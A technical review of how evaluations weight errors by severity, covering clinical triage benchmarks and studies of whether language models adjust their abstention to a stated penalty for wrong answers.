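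Suppose 100 emergency calls all need protection. A system that defers every call by asking for clarification has a risk of 10. A system that handles 90 correctly and takes an unsafe action on the other ten also has a risk of 10. Few emergency services would consider these systems equally good, and Mangla lists the low weight on deferring such calls among the scheme's ambiguities. If a deferral counted 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first system's risk would be 50.

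Replacing the weights of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking unchanged. Every system faces the same mix of scenarios, so the scenario weights change the ranking only if some systems do relatively badly on the most dangerous calls. The weights for asking, doing nothing and acting unsafely matter more because systems differ greatly in how often they do each. Raising the penalty for deferral to half an error, or counting only unsafe actions, reordered the middle of the ranking.

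### Where weights come from

Gabriel and Olawuyi, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues, and Mangla all set their own weights. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, a company that runs a clinical AI platform in Nigerian health centres. They call their weights illustrative and say a health system would have to adjust them before use. Mangla takes most of the correct actions from written rules and sector practice, but those sources don't establish that a death is twice as bad as a fraud.

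Asking clinicians is an alternative, but their answers can vary widely with the patient's condition. In the tuberculosis study by Boyles and colleagues, the clinicians' thresholds imply that a missed case is about a quarter as bad as an unnecessary treatment if the patient is stable, and 28 times as bad if the patient is unstable. A single weight for a missed case would therefore misrepresent these clinicians' views. When physicians weigh missed cases less heavily against unnecessary treatment than calculations suggest, as they did for tuberculosis, they may know something that the calculations omit, or regret may be distorting their judgement.

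Researchers can measure patients' preferences with a standard gamble. A person chooses between living with a condition and taking a treatment that will either cure it or kill her. The researchers vary the risk of death until she has no preference. If this happens at a 5% risk, she regards the condition as one-twentieth as bad as death.

An error only sometimes leads to a bad outcome, so a weight for the outcome still has to be converted into a weight for the error. In the Spanish test set, only 22 of the 218 suspected cases had HIV. If missing a suspected case without HIV does no harm, weighting a miss twice as heavily as a false positive treats a missed infection as about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who thinks a missed infection is 100 times as bad would need a ratio of about 10.

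Different errors can be compared in money, and the crash study took its weights from a federal scale of crash costs. The fraud study instead inferred its main cost ratio from the alert system's threshold. This method assumes that whoever set the threshold had balanced the two errors correctly.

Assigning weights automatically from the wording of a case takes the least effort. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) uses keyword rules to sort medical exam questions into 13 categories and gives each category a weight from 1 to 3. A drug name ending in "-statin" or the phrase "most likely" puts a question in a category with a weight of 3. A question about the most likely cause of a cold would therefore get the same weight as one about the most likely cause of sepsis.

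Hossain and colleagues say that these categories are not clinical ground truth, and they use the weights only to evaluate errors. Their system defers whenever its confidence falls below one fixed threshold, regardless of severity, so changing the weights could change the reported number of severe errors without changing its decisions. The system nearly eliminated confident errors on questions with weights of 2.5 or more, but it answered fewer questions and didn't improve the ranking of risky cases.

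### Accuracy also sets weights

Severity weights make a result depend on numbers that someone chose, and critics can reasonably object to that. Using accuracy instead is also a choice of weights, because it counts every error as 1. In the Nigerian benchmark, accuracy counts keeping an emergency patient at the health centre as no worse than referring a mild case to hospital.

Sayin and colleagues make a related argument about systems that can defer. Their measure assumes that a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good. They equate accuracy with a k of zero, but with two classes, ranking systems by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by this measure for any k up to 1. Above 1, accuracy is no longer a reliable guide. The more probable class always has a probability of at least 0.5, and deferring is better only when that probability is below k/(k + 1), which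 is at most 0.5 when k is at most 1. The system therefore answers every case, and its value rises with its accuracy.

Sayin and colleagues tested this on six text classification tasks: detecting hate speech, detecting clickbait and judging the sentiment of four kinds of product review. They compared two to four models on each task. The most accurate model also had the highest value on:

- all six tasks at k = 1
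- four at k = 2
- two at k = 4
- one at k = 8 and at k = 10

On book reviews, the most accurate model was right 74.2% of the time, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, was right 70.4% of the time. At k = 4, the more accurate model had a value of −0.16, worse than deferring every review, while logistic regression had a value of 0.10. Much of this gap came from overconfidence, but logistic regression still had the higher value after recalibration, at 0.11 compared with −0.01.

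Weighting errors by severity was not enough to identify the best model once deferral was allowed. On electronics reviews, with a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the model with the lowest weighted error had a value of −0.245 with deferral. Logistic regression had a higher weighted error but a value of 0.282, because it was better at identifying which reviews to defer.

These tasks involve short texts and low stakes, and the range of k is hypothetical. Sayin and colleagues say they have never met a product manager who gave right and wrong answers equal weight. This observation comes from their work with companies, not a survey, but it suggests that equal weights rarely reflect what users want.

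Every evaluation needs weights, but that doesn't make a particular set better than equal weights. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last of the three triage models by accuracy and first under the system-sustainability matrix. If nobody intended to value a delayed emergency at less than 3, equal weights would have been the safer choice.

### What a range of weights can settle

A clinic often needs to know only whether the ratio between its severity weights is above or below a break-even point. Suppose a patient referred too late, or not at all, is weighted r times as heavily as one referred too urgently. From the counts in the first table, the weighted error totals are 4r + 70 for Claude, 21r + 43 for Llama 3.3 70B, 106r + 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 100 for referring everyone immediately. The middle column below shows the values of r for which each option has the lowest total. The last column repeats the calculation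 for a clinic where 70% of patients are mild cases, 25% need a same-day referral and 5% are emergencies.

| Cheapest option | Range of r, benchmark patients | Range of r, mostly mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | below 0.48 | below 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 to 1.6 | never |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 | 3.6 to 24 |
| Refer everyone at once | above 7.5 | above 24 |

For the benchmark's patients, an official who sets r at 2 and one who sets it at 7 would choose the same model, so they don't need to agree on r. An official who sets r at 1 would choose a different model.

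The range also depends on the mix of patients. Gabriel and Olawuyi included many emergencies to test safety. In the clinic with mostly mild cases, an official who sets r at 3 should choose Llama 3.1 8B over Claude, even though Llama delays 77% of emergencies. An official who finds that unacceptable could give those delays a separate, higher weight or set a limit on them.

Chance also affects Claude's range, because Claude kept only four same-day patients at the centre. If it had kept eight and made the same number of overly urgent referrals, the upper end of the range for the benchmark patients would have been 3.75 instead of 7.5.

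A sensitivity test can also give a stable answer to a narrow question. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues compared two versions of their model under five sets of penalties, and the same version performed better each time. But by the formulas above, a system with correct probabilities should defer every uncertain case under one set and cases with a probability between about 12% and 38% under another, and it would gain nothing from deferral under the other three. The test can help a hospital choose between the two versions, but not decide how many patients to send to its doctors.

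Researchers can make such disputes easier to resolve by choosing the range of cost ratios before they see the results, as the kidney study did with its seven, and by publishing the number of each kind of error. The Nigerian benchmark's published counts revealed the inconsistency in its balanced costs, and a health centre can use them to apply its own weights without rerunning the models. People still have to decide whose weights to use. A hospital with no free beds may set r below 1.6, while a patient with a fever may set it far higher.

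## Language models told the penalty for a wrong answer

The triage and voice-agent benchmarks applied their cost tables after the systems had answered. A user can also state the penalty in a language model's prompt, for example that a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. If models acted on such instructions, the same model could answer more often when unsure in a quiz than it would in a pharmacy.

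### The threshold for a stated penalty

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −b, as in Sayin and colleagues' measure with b in place of k. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · b. By Chow's rule, the model should answer only if this is above zero, which means

p > b/(1 + b).

| Penalty b | Answer if p is above | Expected score of an answer with p = 0.8 |
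|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at b = 3 but abstain at b = 9, where answering loses one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, as in the last row).

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang state the rule in another form. Their prompt gives a threshold t and awards t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right, so the model should answer when p is above t. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of b = 3. An earlier preprint by the same four paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67%.

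### Frontier models that scored worse than silence

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which reward only accuracy encourage guessing, because a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, summarises their case study of four frontier models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

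The answers they did give must therefore have been right less than 75% and 90% of the time. Three different faults could produce this result:

- Poor calibration: the model follows the rule, but its probabilities are too high. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, and those answers are right 80% of the time, it loses a point per answer at b = 9.
- Ignoring the penalty: the model answers the same questions at b = 9 as at b = 1.
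- Inconsistent choices: the model declines a question at b = 1 but answers it at b = 9, which no fixed estimate of p can justify.

A score or an abstention rate alone cannot tell these faults apart.

### Willingness to abstain and obedience to the threshold

Moon designed a study to separate them. It tests four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. It uses three versions of each, taken after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and at release. The models answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives abstention rates on 500 questions and includes two larger models.

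| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The extra line made the models abstain far more often, but raising the penalty ninefold had almost no effect. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points on average as the penalty rose. The 93% figure leaves little room for a rise, but Phi-4 had plenty of room and its abstention rate changed by less than three points. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention was 24% when Moon stated the rule as a three-point penalty, 10% and 35% under two paraphrases,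 and 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" and gave no threshold.

Under the rule alone, all 12 versions scored worse at t = 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. When they had to answer, they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions, so they should have declined many.

Moon looked for inconsistent choices by comparing each model's decisions on the same question at five thresholds. On average, 13.5% of questions had at least one reversal, where the model declined at a lower threshold and answered at a higher one. The worst version had reversals on 40% of questions. Moon acknowledges that a higher threshold in the prompt might change the model's estimate of p, in which case some reversals would not be inconsistent.

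In another test, the models didn't have to estimate p. For 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer. With a stated probability between 60% and 85%, the rule requires an answer at t = 0.5 and an abstention at t = 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Poor calibration can't fully explain the low score, although Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability.

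Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31. But the table shows that they barely used the threshold when they had to judge their own answers unaided. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a prompt but fail to compare its confidence in its own answer with a threshold.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) describe larger models more favourably in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

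GPT-4o first answered every question and was right on 63.7%. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option, which they corrected using a separate set of questions. They then let it abstain and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

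However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very efficiently. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%, so at any penalty above about 2.2 it would have scored better by abstaining on every question. The confidence measure ranked right answers above wrong ones 90% of the time. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, answering only the most confident 43% of questions would have given about 94% accuracy.

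To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They took its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But they defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the push may have acted on Gemma's tendency to abstain as well as its confidence in the answer.

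The last experiment told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The most likely of four options has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question. The prompt may have encouraged abstention by describing it as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Gemma abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results reflect a well-chosen prompt rather than a typical one.

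### Announcing a reward for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model about a reward for abstaining as well as a penalty for errors. In their main setting, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p > 0.7. The prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

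Zong and colleagues make the model give its best guess after each abstention, which shows whether the model withheld mostly wrong answers or just answered less often. With GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, I-CALM withheld 63.6% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 80.8% of those that would have been right.

The next table compares methods for GPT-5 mini. The last column applies the announced payoffs to the published rates.

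| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Payoff per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | −5 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 34 |
| Threshold on stated confidence, same share answered | 56.4% | 32.3% | 37 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 40 |
| Permission to reply "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 45 |

I-CALM greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's errors, but under I-CALM's payoffs the model would still have done better by abstaining every time. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, and they needed to be right at least 70% of the time for answering to be worthwhile. Simply telling GPT-5 mini that it could abstain gave the highest payoff, but the same instruction made Llama-3-8B answer only 0.2% of questions.

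Zong and colleagues judge their method mainly by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. By that measure, I-CALM beat a threshold on stated confidence for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B but not for GPT-5 mini, and the improvement averaged 28.7% across the three models. They also found that the reward for abstaining affects behaviour more than the other parts of the prompt do. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, where t is the reward and raising it changed little. Moon's explanation is that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward, and much less to the size of the reward.

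### Applying the threshold afterwards

Alternatively, the model can answer every question, and ordinary software can withhold answers whose confidence scores fall below b/(1 + b). The model then never has to interpret the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models different penalties but not the threshold. Moon reports that the models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty, and that applying the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores.

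Moon's own comparison uses a different confidence score, the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown its answer again and has to choose between "true" and "false". Moon corrected these scores with labelled answers from the same set of questions, then compared the external threshold with the "I abstain" prompt. The results are averages over the 12 versions, converted to points per 100 questions.

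| Penalty b | Answered, prompt | Answered, external threshold | Score, prompt | Score, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 3 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

With the external threshold, the model answers fewer questions as the penalty rises, which did not happen with the prompt. The threshold scores clearly higher than the prompt at b = 1, but its lead at b = 3 could be due to chance. Both methods score far below the 47 points that a system would get by answering only the questions it gets right.

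The scores must be corrected before use. For the released OLMo 3, using the uncorrected scores lost 89 points per 100 questions at b = 3. Correcting them with 100 labelled answers reduced the loss to 4 points, and 200 labelled answers produced a slight gain. The labelled answers must also come from questions similar to those in use. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied it to the more obscure PopQA, the external threshold at b = 3 did 28 points worse than the prompt and also worse than always abstaining.

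### Scientific claims with unequal losses

A single penalty b treats all wrong answers alike. *Knowing When Not to Answer* instead assumes that supporting a false scientific claim is worse than rejecting a true one, because endorsing an ineffective treatment can do more harm than withholding judgement. A language model breaks each claim into the conditions it depends on, and a separate program checks each condition against the published evidence. The system refutes a claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, but supports it only if there is evidence for all of them. It then abstains if its confidence is below a threshold.

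The unequal losses affect the choice between support and refutation, but both use the same threshold. By the formula above, if false support had a penalty of 9 and false refutation a penalty of 3, the system should require a probability of 0.9 to support a claim and 0.75 to refute it. The system's confidence score is also not a probability of being right, since it is based on the critical condition with the most one-sided evidence. A weakly supported condition doesn't lower the score if another has strong support.

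The assumed costs can't determine the threshold either, because the loss is zero both for abstaining and for answering correctly. A system that minimised this loss would never answer, so the user has to decide separately how many claims to have it answer. The experiments, with six language models on two collections of scientific questions, count all errors equally. They show that abstaining at low confidence substantially reduces errors, but they don't measure how much it reduces the errors assigned a higher cost.

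### Training models to follow the penalty

Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 quiz questions. The training examples used thresholds of t = 0.5 and 0.9, and the model was supposed to answer only if its corrected confidence was above the threshold. After training, it answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

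Training at four thresholds removed nearly all the inconsistent choices. The share of questions the model answered fell steadily from 64% at t = 0.3 to 5% at t = 0.75. Its decisions still did not match the rule used in training closely enough to pass Moon's test, and the brevity line again made it answer 93%. Qwen2.5-7B responded better to the original training. At t = 0.75, a threshold not used in its training, it gained about 9 points per 100 questions, whereas before training it lost 5. These two results come from one training run each.

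*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines TruthRL, which trains a model by giving it 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Retraining with other rewards for abstaining barely changed how many questions the model answered. TruthRL made fewer errors than the original model with an external confidence threshold when both answered the same number of questions. But when the threshold used the best confidence score, the two methods were equally good at choosing which answers to withhold, and about 84% of the answers each withheld would have been wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that training had made its answers more accurate.

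Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold afterwards. This gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and a lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. An operator can also change the threshold without retraining the model. However, Moon cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained separately for each penalty outperformed an external threshold when the penalty was high.

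### Confidence in the newest models

Recent results on GPT-6 and Gemini 3 concern the models' confidence, not their obedience to a stated penalty, but they are relevant to thresholds applied outside the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to detect five types of hallucination. GPT-6 Sol had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. Applying a threshold of 0.9 to these raw scores, which is the correct threshold for a penalty of b = 9, would therefore lower the error rate among accepted decisions by only about a fifth, since 0.69/0.88 = 0.78.

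Recalibration would lower the inflated scores but not correct their order. GPT-6 Luna's confidence was higher for a right decision than for a wrong one only 67% of the time. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Flash and other models that reason before answering, found even weaker ranking. On hard questions from the SuperGPQA test, a score based on the probabilities of the answer options ranked right answers above wrong ones 58% of the time at the end of the reasoning and 52% shortly before the end. With scores this close to chance, a threshold for b = 9 would withhold right answers almost as often as wrong ones.
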